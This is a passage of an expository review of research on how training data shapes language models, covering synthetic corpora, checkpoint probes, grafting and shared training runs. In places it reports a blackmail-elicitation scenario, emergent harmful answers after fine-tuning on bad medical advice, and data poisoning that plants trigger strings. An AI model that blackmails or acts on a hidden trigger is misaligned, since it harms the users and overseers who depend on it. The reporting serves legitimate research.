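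The model also began to hallucinate at about the time it began to learn facts. The researchers tested it on 16,000 people who had never appeared in training. An ideal model with no information about these people would have spread its probability over all the possible answers. Shortly after the plateau, the trained model's loss on them rose above the ideal model's, which means it was giving too much probability to wrong answers. It was still less confident about these people than about those in its training data, so its confidence partly indicated whether it had learned the answer. Hallucination in this setting did not require false statements in the training data, since every biography agreed with the invented facts.

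When the finished model was fine-tuned on new people, its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, while it had learned very little about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped it recover but did not prevent the initial drop. The model's attention hardly changed, so the damage was probably in the layers that store the facts. Further training on people the model had already read about was much safer. In one such experiment, its accuracy on the less common people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. Most of these experiments used one seed, so small differences between them mean little. The main learning curves and the test of population size used five seeds.

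### Mathematics problems with known solutions

The biographies test recall, but researchers can build reasoning problems in the same way. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models* (Part 2.1), wrote a generator called iGSM, which produces school-style word problems. It first creates a graph of quantities, in which each quantity depends on others, and then describes the graph in English sentences in random order. In an example that Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, give, the facts are roughly these:

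- Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut).
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.
- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.

The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. The model has to work out that there are 21 manatees, each with 18 ilea and 21 glands, and that the walruses are irrelevant. All arithmetic is modulo 23 to keep the numbers small, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. Each manatee has 18 + 21 = 39 organs, which reduces to 16. The marsh therefore has 21 × 16 = 336 organs, which reduces to 14.

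Ye and colleagues tested whether a model learns to reason about such problems or memorises types of solution. They reduced every solution to a template by removing the numbers and names, then used a hash of the template to assign it to either training or testing, so no test problem shared a template with any training problem. The harder version of the data has at least 90 trillion templates, far too many for a model with about 100 million parameters to memorise. The test set also included problems that needed up to 32 operations, while training problems needed at most 21.

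A GPT-2-style model solved about 99% of new problems of the lengths seen in training, and its accuracy fell only to about 80% on the hardest long ones. A program checked every step, so a correct final answer reached by luck did not count. The model also nearly always left out unnecessary calculations. Simple classifiers could predict from its internal state, before it wrote anything, which quantities the solution would need. Ye and colleagues took this as evidence that the model plans ahead. They were careful not to claim that the findings apply directly to models like GPT-4.

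Puduppully and colleagues used the same generator two years later to test the evidence for planning. Every solution in the original training data was as short as possible, so the model might have copied that style. When they trained a model on solutions that calculated every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its solutions to 15-operation problems were as short as possible, compared with 99.9% for a model trained on short solutions. Nearly all of that 40% were solutions to problems where every quantity was needed for the answer.

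They also noticed that every training question asked about the last quantity in the graph, the one that nothing else depends on. A model could therefore seem to be planning for the question when it was only working towards the end of the graph. To test this, they kept the text of each problem but asked about a different quantity. Among correct answers to 20-operation problems, the share with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and in problems with more irrelevant sentences it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Most of the extra steps led towards the end of the graph, which fits this explanation. But a model that always worked towards the end would have included such steps in most of its solutions, and this model did so in fewer than a tenth. Its choice of steps seems to depend partly on the question and partly on a habit from training.

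This reanalysis also found that correct answers became a less reliable sign of valid working as problems got longer. The share of correct final answers with invalid working rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 31.6% at 23. At 23 operations, working was usually marked invalid because a step used the wrong quantities or because the checking program could not parse the text. Nobody could have counted such errors automatically in ordinary text. Even total control over the data has limits, though. Ye and colleagues knew every rule in their generator, but one of those rules gave the model a shortcut that their main test could not detect.

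### Do small synthetic models resemble real ones?

The main objection to all these experiments is that small models trained on artificial data may learn differently from the models people use. In Zucchet and colleagues' corpus, every document is a biography and no fact follows from any other. A real model has to learn grammar, programming and millions of related facts at the same time, and those tasks may compete with or help one another. Even where the pattern is the same, the size of an effect may differ. Zucchet and colleagues found more forgetting than researchers who had slightly altered the training data of a large language model, probably because switching to biographies of entirely new people is a more drastic change than usually occurs in a real model's training.

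In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) tested some synthetic results at a much larger scale. The results came from Part 4.1, which compared architectures with fewer than 100 million parameters on synthetic tasks that each isolated one skill, such as storing facts or following a chain of links between names. For the larger test, Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters on 1 or 2 trillion tokens of web text. Sixteen were transformers, and the other 48 were linear models, a modern type of recurrent network that keeps a fixed-size memory instead of looking back at every earlier token. The linear models came from the gated linear attention (GLA), Gated DeltaNet and Mamba2 families.

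Half of the models had Canon layers, an addition that came out of the synthetic experiments. A Canon layer gives each token direct access to its neighbours by adding a weighted sum of its own internal representation *h* and those of the three tokens before it:

*h*′ₜ = *h*ₜ + *w*₀⊙*h*ₜ + *w*₁⊙*h*ₜ₋₁ + *w*₂⊙*h*ₜ₋₂ + *w*₃⊙*h*ₜ₋₃

The weights *w* are learned, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. In a transformer, these layers add at most 0.15% to the parameter count. Models with and without them trained on the same data, almost always in the same order.

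| Prediction from models with under 100 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.3–8 billion parameters, 1–2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | No clear gain | Held in all eight matched pairs |
| Canon layers help GLA most, then Gated DeltaNet, then Mamba2 | Not visible | Held in almost every case |
| With Canon layers, GLA matches Gated DeltaNet and beats Mamba2 | All differences within noise | Held |
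| With Canon layers, transformers cope better with long texts if they use less position information | Held | Held for the two changes together |
| Linear models are worse at retrieving information from the prompt | Gap visible but less convincing | Held |
| Linear models learn multi-step reasoning more slowly | All models failed | Still not visible |

Allen-Zhu tested retrieval by giving the models five sentences stating people's birth years, scattered through unrelated text, and asking for one of the years. With 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, both 8-billion-parameter transformers answered more than 97% of the questions correctly, while the best linear model of that size answered 68%. Yet the linear models matched or exceeded the transformers' average score on 13 standard benchmarks.

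Other findings were new. The 8-billion-parameter transformer with Canon layers needed about 28% fewer tokens to match the ordinary transformer's final score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects. GLA and Gated DeltaNet also improved when a component called the output gate was made much smaller and the freed parameters were used elsewhere in the layer, although the direct comparisons behind this claim are unpublished. The most surprising result came from a test in which Allen-Zhu told the models three people's birth years, then named another person born in the same year as each of them. When asked when someone in the second group was born, without being able to write out their reasoning, almost all the models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Only the largest transformers reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage.

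Allen-Zhu argues from these results that ordinary pretraining at modest scale can hide real differences between architectures. At 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the benefit of Canon layers was smaller than the variation between seeds, so the experiment could not reliably detect it. The benefit was clear in the larger runs, but these also used better data, so the extra tokens may not be the only reason. Even the larger runs can't show which architecture is better at multi-step reasoning, because two models that are both guessing will get the same score. A synthetic corpus can contain enough examples of a skill for small models to learn it, which reveals differences between architectures at a hundredth to a thousandth of the cost. One of the 8-billion-parameter runs cost roughly $100,000.

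The argument that the real experiment was too small is convincing for Canon layers, because the predicted gain did appear. Without such confirmation, the same argument could excuse almost any failed prediction, and the prediction about multi-step reasoning is still unconfirmed. Allen-Zhu also developed both the synthetic tasks and the Canon layers, and ran each design at two or three learning rates instead of repeating runs with different random seeds. The baseline was not weak, however, since the ordinary 8-billion-parameter transformer scored 2.5 points higher on ten benchmarks than a similar model that Nvidia had trained on the same data.

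These successes support synthetic findings about data only indirectly, because the predictions were about which architecture learns better and each comparison kept the data fixed. They show that small models trained on synthetic data can resemble large ones in some respects, but not that five rewordings of a fact would have the same effect in a web corpus, or that a model trained on real text learns facts after a plateau.

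There is some more direct evidence for the effect of rewording. Allen-Zhu and Li report that other researchers later confirmed their results with Llama-7B, a model pretrained on ordinary text. Nvidia has also built a web corpus, Nemotron-CC, partly by having a language model rewrite documents. Allen-Zhu reports that 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens of it scored on average 3 and 7 points higher than models trained on two well-known corpora that had been filtered but not rewritten. However, Nvidia also filtered Nemotron-CC differently from those corpora, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from the rewriting.

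## When can continued training from a checkpoint stand in for a full run?

Continual-pretraining experiments change only a short stretch of a model's training. How far their results apply to a full run depends on what the researchers want to know and how they restart training.

### What a probe requires

Researchers load a checkpoint's weights and optimizer state, then feed the model the batches it originally received next, with some documents changed. After hundreds or thousands of steps on the original learning-rate schedule, they compare the result with a control. The next public checkpoint can serve as the control, but fresh reruns on the unchanged batches are better, since even runs with the same setup differ somewhat.

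For continued training to stand in for a full run, the developer must have published intermediate checkpoints, the optimizer state for each, the training text in its exact order, and the training code and settings. Few developers publish all of this. König and colleagues note that even for models with public weights, the pretraining mixture is often unknown. Much of this work has therefore used the OLMo models, whose developers publish everything required.

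### Watching a model learn and forget invented facts

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) used probes to follow individual facts from one training step to the next. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, so that the facts could not have been in any checkpoint's training data. They then resumed training the 7-billion-parameter OLMo from three checkpoints, taken after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens.

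The model trained on 40 of the passages once, another 40 ten times in the same words, and another 40 ten times in different words. Repeated exposures came 100 steps apart, and 1,500 steps of ordinary training followed. Each passage had 15 test sentences. Some were copied from the passage, some paraphrased it, and some required combining several of its statements. The score was the log-probability the model gave to the words that completed each sentence.

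The score rose within a few steps of each exposure and then fell again, but the gains from repeated exposures accumulated. Exact repeats raised the score more than paraphrases did but were forgotten faster, and the two ended at about the same level. The 7-billion-parameter model learned more from each exposure than a 1-billion-parameter one. Checkpoints at 1.5 trillion tokens learned no more from an exposure than those at 170 billion, which suggests that the choice of checkpoint may not matter much for new facts.

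To describe forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculated *R*, the share of the peak gain that was left *t* steps after the peak. It fell in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of time:

*R*(*t*₁) − *R*(*t*₂) ≈ *a* · log₁₀(*t*₂/*t*₁)

For exact repeats at the middle checkpoint, the model lost 25% of its peak gain on sentences taken from the passage each time the number of steps grew tenfold (*a* = 0.25). For paraphrased passages, it lost 21% (*a* = 0.21).

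If the trend continued, the gain from exact repeats would disappear after roughly 100 billion tokens. Chang and colleagues proposed that a model never learns a fact whose mentions are too far apart, because it forgets each mention before the next one. This would help explain why models do badly on rare facts. But they had followed forgetting for only about 6 billion tokens, so the threshold is a long extrapolation. In Banaei and colleagues' later midtraining run, early documents still had some effect at the end, perhaps because the learning rate was falling.

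Two of the 2024 findings show that a probe's results can depend on learning rate and batch size. The model forgot repeated passages more slowly at the latest checkpoint, but this difference vanished when the researchers used the same learning rate at all three checkpoints. When they cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, the model learned more from each exposure, but they extrapolated that the gain would disappear dozens of times sooner, counted in tokens. A team that shrinks the batch to save money will probably exaggerate both learning and forgetting.

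Continuing from a checkpoint saves a lot of computing time, even with full-sized batches. Each probe of 2,500 steps took about three days on eight A100 processors. The latest checkpoint came after about 360,000 steps, so at that speed the same processors would have needed more than a year to reach it from scratch.

### The recipe in *Rewriting History*

Invented facts are convenient, but researchers also want to explain things that a model learned from its ordinary data. Nadkarni and colleagues set out a general recipe for this. Let *M*ₜ₋₁ and *M*ₜ be two successive checkpoints, and let *D*ₜ be the text that the model read between them. The researchers choose *E*, a set of test items on which *M*ₜ shows the behaviour. They search *D*ₜ for documents related to those items and change them, which gives *D*′ₜ. They then train *M*ₜ₋₁ on *D*′ₜ to get a new model, *M*′ₜ, and calculate

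effect = score of *M*′ₜ on *E* − score of *M*ₜ on *E*

In practice, they also repeated the training on the unchanged *D*ₜ several times and used the average of those runs in place of the original *M*ₜ.

They tried the recipe on the early training of OLMo 2, when the models learned most of the test items. They changed 500 steps for the 1-billion-parameter model and 150 for the 7-billion-parameter one. Because the changes came so early, the results describe how models first pick up a fact or a bias, which may not be what maintains it in the finished model.

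**Completing facts.** The test items were unfinished sentences such as "The capital city of Greece is", with a list of possible answers. A fact counted as learned at a checkpoint if the model first got it right there and kept getting it right for thousands of steps. Between 62 and 367 facts qualified, depending on the model and the stretch of training. When the team replaced documents mentioning both halves of a fact, accuracy fell on these facts but hardly changed on all others. In a further experiment, the replacement documents stated the same kind of fact about other things, such as other countries' capitals. Accuracy fell about as much as it had with unrelated documents, so the model needed the particular pair of names and not just practice with sentences about capitals.

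The team also tried to teach facts early by moving up documents from the next stretch of training. Accuracy rose in every case but never reached 100%, even though the original model had learned all of these facts by the following checkpoint.

**Gender bias.** The test used pairs of sentences in which the model interpreted the one with the stereotypical pronoun correctly and the one with the opposite pronoun incorrectly. The pronoun swaps that reduced this bias changed 4.5% to 12.1% of documents but only 0.4% to 0.7% of tokens. There is less evidence for the larger model, which had 29 suitable pairs for male-stereotyped occupations and 18 for female-stereotyped ones, compared with 82 and 91 for the smaller model.

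**Multiple-choice questions.** Many exam questions don't contain two names to search for, so the team searched for related documents with BM25, which compares keywords, and DPR, which compares numerical summaries of meaning. For each question, they replaced the 1,000 highest-ranked documents. Always giving the most common answer would score 25% to 28%.

| Test and model size | Questions | Accuracy, unchanged data | Keyword matches replaced | Meaning matches replaced |
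|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 1 billion | 160 | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% |
| MMLU, 7 billion | 77 | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% |
| OpenBookQA, 1 billion | 47 | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% |
| OpenBookQA, 7 billion | 50 | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% |
| SciQ, 1 billion | 424 | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% |
| SciQ, 7 billion | 353 | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% |

Replacing the keyword matches hurt performance more in every row. Those documents were more relevant on average, but they also tended to be longer. For the smaller model on MMLU, the keyword edit changed 17.9% of tokens and the other edit changed 10.9%, so part of the difference may come from how much text was replaced.

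### Why the edits only partly worked

In all six rows, the models still did much better than the baseline. One likely reason is that the searches were imprecise. Nadkarni and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge a sample of the matched documents. Only 10% to 61% of them, depending on the test and the search method, contained enough information to answer the question. The searches probably also missed relevant documents, and a model might piece an answer together from several documents that don't look relevant individually.

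Text from before the checkpoint may also have contributed, but it can't fully explain the results on fact completion. When the team removed every mention of either name from the later training data, the models did not learn the facts, even though they had been trained on the same earlier text. They seem to have needed mentions after the checkpoint too, unless that much broader edit disrupted learning in other ways.

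The finding that the edited documents had an effect still stands, since they don't have to be the only cause. But researchers can't subtract the result of a short probe from the model's total knowledge and attribute the rest to something else.

### When a short probe misleads

Earlier knowledge is the biggest problem when the question is about removing training data. Bordt and Pawelczyk use short probes to check whether experiments in the same run affect one another, but they could not find a suitable probe for one of their memorisation experiments. That experiment required certain texts to be absent from the whole of training, and removing them for 100 steps had no significant effect on what the model had memorised. They add that memorisation may depend on the rest of the corpus in complicated ways, which would make it hard to imitate with any short change to the data.

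Earlier training can also affect how a model learns new text. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) found that the way a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model learned a sequence varied with the sequence's overlap with the pretraining corpus. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the same inserted document could have a different effect on a checkpoint already trained on similar ones.

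A probe also fits the copies of a passage into fewer steps than a full run would. Ten copies within 1,000 steps are very different from ten copies spread over 360,000, and teams usually test the model soon after the last copy. By Chang and colleagues' formula with *a* = 0.25, a model would lose another half of its peak gain between 100 and 10,000 steps after the peak. A team that stopped at 100 steps would count this temporary gain as learning.

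The learning rate causes a different problem, because it is still high at most intermediate checkpoints. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) measured its effect in *EvoLM*. They trained models on 20 billion and 40 billion tokens, letting the learning rate fall all the way in each run, and compared them with checkpoints taken at the same token counts from a 160-billion-token run. They then fine-tuned every model in the same way on 100,000 examples and tested it on the two easiest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The table gives the share of problems that each model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

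| Model | Average on six language benchmarks, before fine-tuning | MATH level 1 | MATH level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, complete run | 46.4% | 17.9% | 15.1% |
| 20 billion tokens, intermediate checkpoint | 46.1% | 11.4% | 12.6% |
| 40 billion tokens, complete run | 49.4% | 18.0% | 14.9% |
| 40 billion tokens, intermediate checkpoint | 49.1% | 9.4% | 8.7% |

The checkpoints looked almost as good as the complete runs before fine-tuning, but much worse afterwards. Qi and colleagues conclude that an intermediate checkpoint is a poor stand-in for a finished model. This is less of a problem for probes, because both models start from the same checkpoint and much of its weakness may cancel out in the comparison. But if neither model can do a task yet, a change in the data can't show up in the score. Letting the learning rate fall to zero in both runs, as Bordt and Pawelczyk did when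 they adapted a public checkpoint, reduces this risk but takes more compute.

### Fine-tuning as a substitute for pretraining

Many researchers skip intermediate checkpoints and fine-tune the finished model on the data they want to study. This takes the least compute but is also the least like pretraining. König and colleagues argue that it has distorted privacy research, where a common question is whether an outsider can tell that a particular text was in the training data (membership inference). Experimenters often fine-tune on a small set of texts for several passes, whereas a model in pretraining may be trained on a text once and then on billions of other tokens. The experiments therefore tend to overstate how much a pretrained model reveals about its training data, and developers who rely on them might sacrifice performance for protection they don't need.

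Other work on membership inference supports the premise. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reviews studies that consistently found fine-tuned models much more vulnerable than pretrained ones, and attributes the difference to small datasets and repeated passes. Apparent successes against pretrained models often came from differences between the two groups of test documents, the same problem that Banaei and colleagues found with LaTeX and PDF files. Fine-tuning is still the right experiment for a hospital that plans to fine-tune a model on its own records. It may also approximate pretraining reasonably well for texts with many copies on the web.

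The two kinds of training may also store text differently. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) trained classifiers on the internal state of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to recognise text the model had memorised during pretraining. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on a new string until it gave each token a probability of about 74% or more. The classifiers did no better than chance on the new string at six of seven depths in the network, and barely better at the seventh. This is a reason for caution rather than a general result, because the model is tiny and the experiment used only a few strings.

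*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports a larger comparison by a team at DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data. The team trained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens of general text, then fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens from a specialised field. For other models, they also mixed the same specialised text into pretraining, as up to 5% of the tokens. After fine-tuning, the models pretrained with the specialised text had a lower loss on unseen text from the field, by 0.8% for chemistry, 1.5% for mathematical proofs and 2.0% for written music. They also forgot less general knowledge during fine-tuning.

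The second group had trained on the specialised text more often, with up to 33 passes before fine-tuning began. The extra exposure alone doesn't explain the result, because the team fine-tuned every model until its loss on unseen text stopped falling, and more passes would have raised that loss. The researchers think the general text around the specialised documents kept the models from overfitting, meaning learning the particular documents at the expense of the field. The experiment shows that fine-tuning alone could not reproduce the effect of having the data in pretraining, but it doesn't isolate timing, since the amount of exposure also differed.

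### Grafting

Probes on a base model leave out post-training, which is a serious gap for anyone interested in how an assistant behaves. Suppose a team wants to know what would happen if the training data contained documents describing an AI that cares about animal welfare. The full procedure is to add the documents in midtraining and repeat all of post-training. The usual shortcut is to train the finished assistant directly on the documents. In October 2026, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, proposed a different shortcut that they call grafting. They train the base model on the documents, record how its weights change, and add that change to the assistant:

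grafted weights = assistant weights + (base weights after the documents − base weights before them)

The graft would match the full procedure exactly if post-training changed the weights in the same way whether or not the model had read the documents. In reality the changes will differ, so the question is how closely the graft approximates the full procedure.

Grafting does less damage than direct training to an assistant's ability to tell real things from made-up ones. After direct training on documents that mention invented organisations, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B assigned a 55% probability to Harry Potter being real, compared with 25% for the grafted model and 1% for the original assistant. The advantage depends on starting from the base model. With Olmo 3, changes learned at any later stage of training did much more damage to the final assistant.

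Nutter and colleagues ran the full procedure on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model to compare it with grafting, using animal-welfare documents and 200,000 post-training examples. They trained the control model on ordinary text of the same length in place of the documents.

| Measure | Control | Full procedure | Graft | Direct training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the intended behaviour (0–100) | 29 | 46 | 72 | 66 |
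| Correct answers to school mathematics problems | 82% | 92% | 65% | 3% |
| Strength and consistency of preferences (0–100) | 18 | 16 | 14 | 11 |

The graft came closer than direct training did to the full procedure's results on mathematics and preferences. It was further off on the behaviour the documents were meant to produce, raising the score by 43 points over the control, compared with only 17 for the full procedure.

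The gap was wider in a test with 120-billion-parameter Nemotron models. Another team had midtrained one of these models on documents about the values it should have, then post-trained both it and a control. In a scenario designed to elicit blackmail, the control used blackmail in 45% of trials after post-training, the midtrained model in 32.5%, and the graft in 0.2%. The graft's effect was in the right direction, but it was about 45 percentage points instead of 12.5. Post-training had removed much of the benefit of midtraining, whereas the researchers added the graft after post-training, so its effect was not reduced in this way. Nutter and colleagues present grafting as a way to restore the lost benefit. It may be, but the graft's result is a poor predictor of what the full procedure would produce.

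Grafts can also hide an effect. Fine-tuning an assistant on bad medical advice can lead it to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Direct training produced harmful answers 15.0% of the time, but a graft learned from the same conversations produced them only 0.13% of the time. The graft's rate reached 15.8% only when the researchers tripled the change they added. They saw this mismatch with conversations but not with ordinary documents.

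### When a probe is good enough

For some questions, continued training from a checkpoint is the actual experiment rather than a substitute for a full run. If a team wants to know what effect a document has in midtraining, the checkpoint from just before midtraining is the right place to start, and the team can feasibly run the stage to its end.

Briefly removing data from continued training tends to understate how much the data matter over a full training run, because the model has already learned from similar text. Inserting text shortly before a test tends to overstate what the model would retain over a full run. Finding no effect from removal is therefore weak evidence that the data are unimportant. If a large, recent insertion has no effect, however, that is fairly strong evidence that a smaller or earlier one would do little, provided the model is capable of the task.

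A sound continued-training experiment uses either data that are new to the checkpoint or a checkpoint from before the model learned the behaviour. The number of copies of each changed document, their spacing and their share of each batch should be close to those in the full run. After the last changed document, ordinary training should continue, with repeated tests, until the effect stops shrinking. If the question is about a finished assistant, the models being compared also need to complete learning-rate decay and post-training.

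Even then, the only direct check is to run the full procedure in at least one case that the team has the resources for. The check has to cover the outcome of interest, since a match on one outcome doesn't guarantee a match on another. In the animal-welfare test, the grafted and fully trained models showed almost the same level of belief that the entities invented for the documents were real, yet the effect on behaviour was two and a half times as large in the grafted model.

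## Can many experiments share one training run?

Full pretraining runs are expensive even for medium-sized models. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, which took about 20,000 hours of H100 processor time each. Testing one change this way, with three seeds each for the changed model and the control, would take 120,000 hours. Allen-Zhu's $100,000 runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, took about 40,000 hours each on the newer H200. Many questions about training data concern only a tiny share of the corpus, so researchers could save a lot of compute by testing several changes in the same run.

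Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments in one training run. They retrained the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens. This took 15 days on eight H100 GPUs, and ten separate runs would have taken about ten times as long. They reasoned that because a language model already learns many tasks at once, changes to the data for several unrelated tasks should not affect one another.

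### Ten experiments in one model

| Experiment | Change to the training data | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark contamination | Test questions with their answers, in 4 to 144 copies | 106 million |
| Privacy markers | Dialogues, most ending in unusual tokens | 246 million |
| Verbatim completion | Every exact copy of 1,000 memorised passages removed | 1.1 billion |
| Poisoning | Examples that link a trigger to unwanted behaviour | 235 million |
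| Forgetting | Nine whole batches replaced | 19 million |
| Knowledge | Paraphrased texts about invented subjects | 26 million |
| Mathematics | 500,000 synthetic word problems | 180 million |
| Watermarks | Random noise added to the model's input | 210 million |
| News | Articles in 1 to 100 copies, whole or in pieces | 152 million |
| Ordinary replacement | Text swapped for other text from the same corpus | 1.5 billion |

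Together these changes affected 1.8% of the tokens. Most of the new text came from the same corpus, so only about 0.6% of training consisted of text or noise that the model would not otherwise have been trained on. Bordt and Pawelczyk reported no results for the last two experiments. As a first trial of sharing a run between teams, another research group designed the ordinary-replacement experiment without knowing the details of the other experiments.

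The first five experiments repeated published work.

**Benchmark contamination.** Four copies of a test question and its answer raised accuracy on such questions by about 1 percentage point compared with held-out questions, and 144 copies raised it by 19 points. Another group of questions appeared only early in the run, and the model forgot most of what it had gained from them. By the end, the effect was still detectable for 4 and 144 copies but not for 12 or 36. Contamination is unlikely to explain the result for four copies, and the researchers suspect that the groups of questions differed in difficulty to begin with.

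**Privacy markers.** It was easier to tell that the model had trained on a dialogue if the dialogue ended in a rare token. Tokens to which the model assigned low probability worked less well, and random tokens worked worst. The order was the same in the original study, which used fine-tuning, so this result shows that it also holds in pretraining.

**Verbatim completion.** The researchers found passages, such as software licences, that an existing OLMo 2 checkpoint could continue word for word, and removed every exact copy from the new model's training data. Given the first 25 tokens of each passage, the new model still produced the next 25 exactly for 74% of them. It had probably learned these passages from slightly different versions that remained in the data.

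One set of poisoned examples, 0.1% of the data, taught the model to repeat the user's prompt whenever the prompt contained a certain string of symbols. Another set, 0.01% of the data, taught it to produce gibberish in response to a different string. When neither string was present, the model behaved much like the control.

After the model trained on a replaced batch, its loss on that batch dropped sharply and reached its lowest point about 25 steps later, probably because the optimizer carries part of each update into later ones. As the model forgot the batch, the loss rose back to the level of a model that had never trained on it.

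Bordt and Pawelczyk count all five replications as successful because the same qualitative patterns appeared. They did not expect the numbers to match, since their model and corpus differed from the originals. For instance, the contamination effects were smaller than in the earlier work, and the verbatim completion rate was well above the original 40%. The replications are good evidence that sharing a run doesn't erase or reverse effects like these, but they can't show whether sharing makes an effect somewhat larger or smaller.

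### A feedback loop, mathematics and watermarks

The remaining three experiments with results were new. In the knowledge experiment, the researchers wanted to find out how much text a model needs to learn a fact, so they let an algorithm adjust the amount during training. They took four of the invented texts from Chang and colleagues' work, had GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase each 10,000 times, and wrote four questions about each. Every 1,000 steps, the algorithm measured the average probability that the model gave to the right answers and compared it with a target that rose steadily through the run:

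target at step *s* = 0.08 × *s* / 100,000

The algorithm doubled the number of paraphrases for the next 1,000 steps if the measured probability was more than 5% below the target, and halved it if the probability was more than 5% above. At step 50,000, for example, the target was 0.04, so a measured value of 0.03 would have led to more paraphrases. Doubling and halving made the number swing too much, so the researchers limited each change to 256 paraphrases after step 19,000 and to 64 after step 59,000.

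The final probability was 0.05, short of the target of 0.08, and the model answered 25% of the questions correctly. By then it had trained on roughly 6.5 million tokens about each text, or 0.003% of its training data. That is a lot of text for 25% accuracy, although paraphrases by a small model may be less informative than natural text.

For the mathematics experiment, the researchers replaced 0.09% of the training data with problems that took at most 10 steps to solve. The problems came from a generator that Ye and colleagues had used earlier, when they trained small models only on its problems. The table gives accuracy on new problems, where guessing would score 4.3%.

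| Steps needed | With inserted problems | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 39.2% |
| 2 | 78.9% | 16.4% |
| 5 | 51.5% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| 12 | 6.4% | 2.6% |

Like the specialised models, this model did slightly better than chance on problems longer than any it had trained on. But the specialised models solved nearly all problems of the lengths in their training data, whereas this one solved fewer than a tenth of the 10-step problems. A small amount of synthetic data in a realistic corpus reproduced the pattern seen in wholly synthetic training, but with much lower accuracy.

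In the watermark experiment, the researchers added random noise to the input token embeddings and recorded it. They later tested whether the model's loss was unusually sensitive to changes in the direction of that noise. This test detected that the model had trained on a text even after a single exposure, and it worked better than adding a rare token. For unmarked text, the loss alone gave no useful signal after one exposure.

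The researchers also trained models with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters on the same altered data. Contamination affected larger models more, and they answered more of the questions about invented subjects. The prompt-repeating attack worked even on the smallest model, but that model failed at the simplest mathematics problems, while the 546-million-parameter model learned some of them. A team that pooled its experiments in a very small model could therefore get a clear result on poisoning but a misleading null result on mathematics.

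### What independence requires

The ten changes barely affected the model's overall performance. Its loss on unseen text was 2.6100, compared with 2.6088 for the control, and its accuracy on 10,000 held-out benchmark questions was 55.2%, compared with the control's 55.5%. This matters to a developer deciding whether to allow experiments in an expensive run. However, it is weak evidence that the experiments did not interfere with one another. Each experiment relies on a small change in the data having a large effect on one particular outcome without moving the average much, and one experiment could affect another's outcome in the same way.

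Interference occurs when one intervention in a run changes the measured outcome of another. Suppose one team inserts answers to a chemistry test to study contamination, while another inserts paraphrased chemistry textbooks to study how models learn facts. The textbooks might also raise the test score, which would lead the first team to overestimate the effect of contamination.

Bordt and Pawelczyk define independence as the absence of any such influence. Let *Y*ᵢ(*S*) be the outcome of experiment *i* in a run that includes the set of experiments *S*. The experiments are independent if

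*Y*ᵢ({*i*}) =ᵈ *Y*ᵢ({*i*} ∪ *T*), for every experiment *i* and every set *T* of the others

The symbol =ᵈ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. In words, an experiment must give the same range of results, with the same probabilities, whether it runs alone or alongside any combination of the others. If so, a single shared run and a single run without any experiments are enough to estimate every effect:

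estimated effect of experiment *i* = *Y*ᵢ(all experiments) − *Y*ᵢ(no experiments)

Checking the condition directly would require a separate training run for each combination of experiments. Ten experiments can be combined in 1,024 ways, so checking them all would defeat the purpose of sharing a run. Direct checks are feasible only for a few combinations and fairly small models. *Hubble* (2025), for example, trained three 1-billion-parameter models with one type of insertion each to compare with a model that had all three types.

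Some interference between experiments is easier to prevent than to measure. The verbatim-completion experiment required certain passages to be absent throughout training, but other experiments were adding text from the same corpus. Bordt and Pawelczyk searched all the inserted text for those passages to make sure no other experiment reintroduced them.

### Testing for interference before training

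Bordt and Pawelczyk also devised a cheaper test that uses continual-pretraining probes:

1. Take a public checkpoint of a similar model and measure the outcome of every experiment.
2. Continue training for 100 steps with about 1% of the tokens replaced by data from the first experiment, and measure every outcome again.
3. Return to the original checkpoint and do the same for each of the other experiments.
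4. Do it once more with the data from all the experiments together.

The results fill a matrix with one row for each set of training data and one column for each outcome. The entry in row *j* and column *i* is *Y*ᵢ({*j*}) − *Y*ᵢ(no experiments), the change in outcome *i* after training on the data of experiment *j*. An invented example, with changes in percentage points, might look like this:

| Data added | Chemistry test | Facts about invented people | Response to a trigger |
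|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers | +12 | 0 | 0 |
| Invented biographies | 0 | +20 | 0 |
| Poisoned chemistry questions | +5 | 0 | +60 |
| All three | +16 | +20 | +60 |

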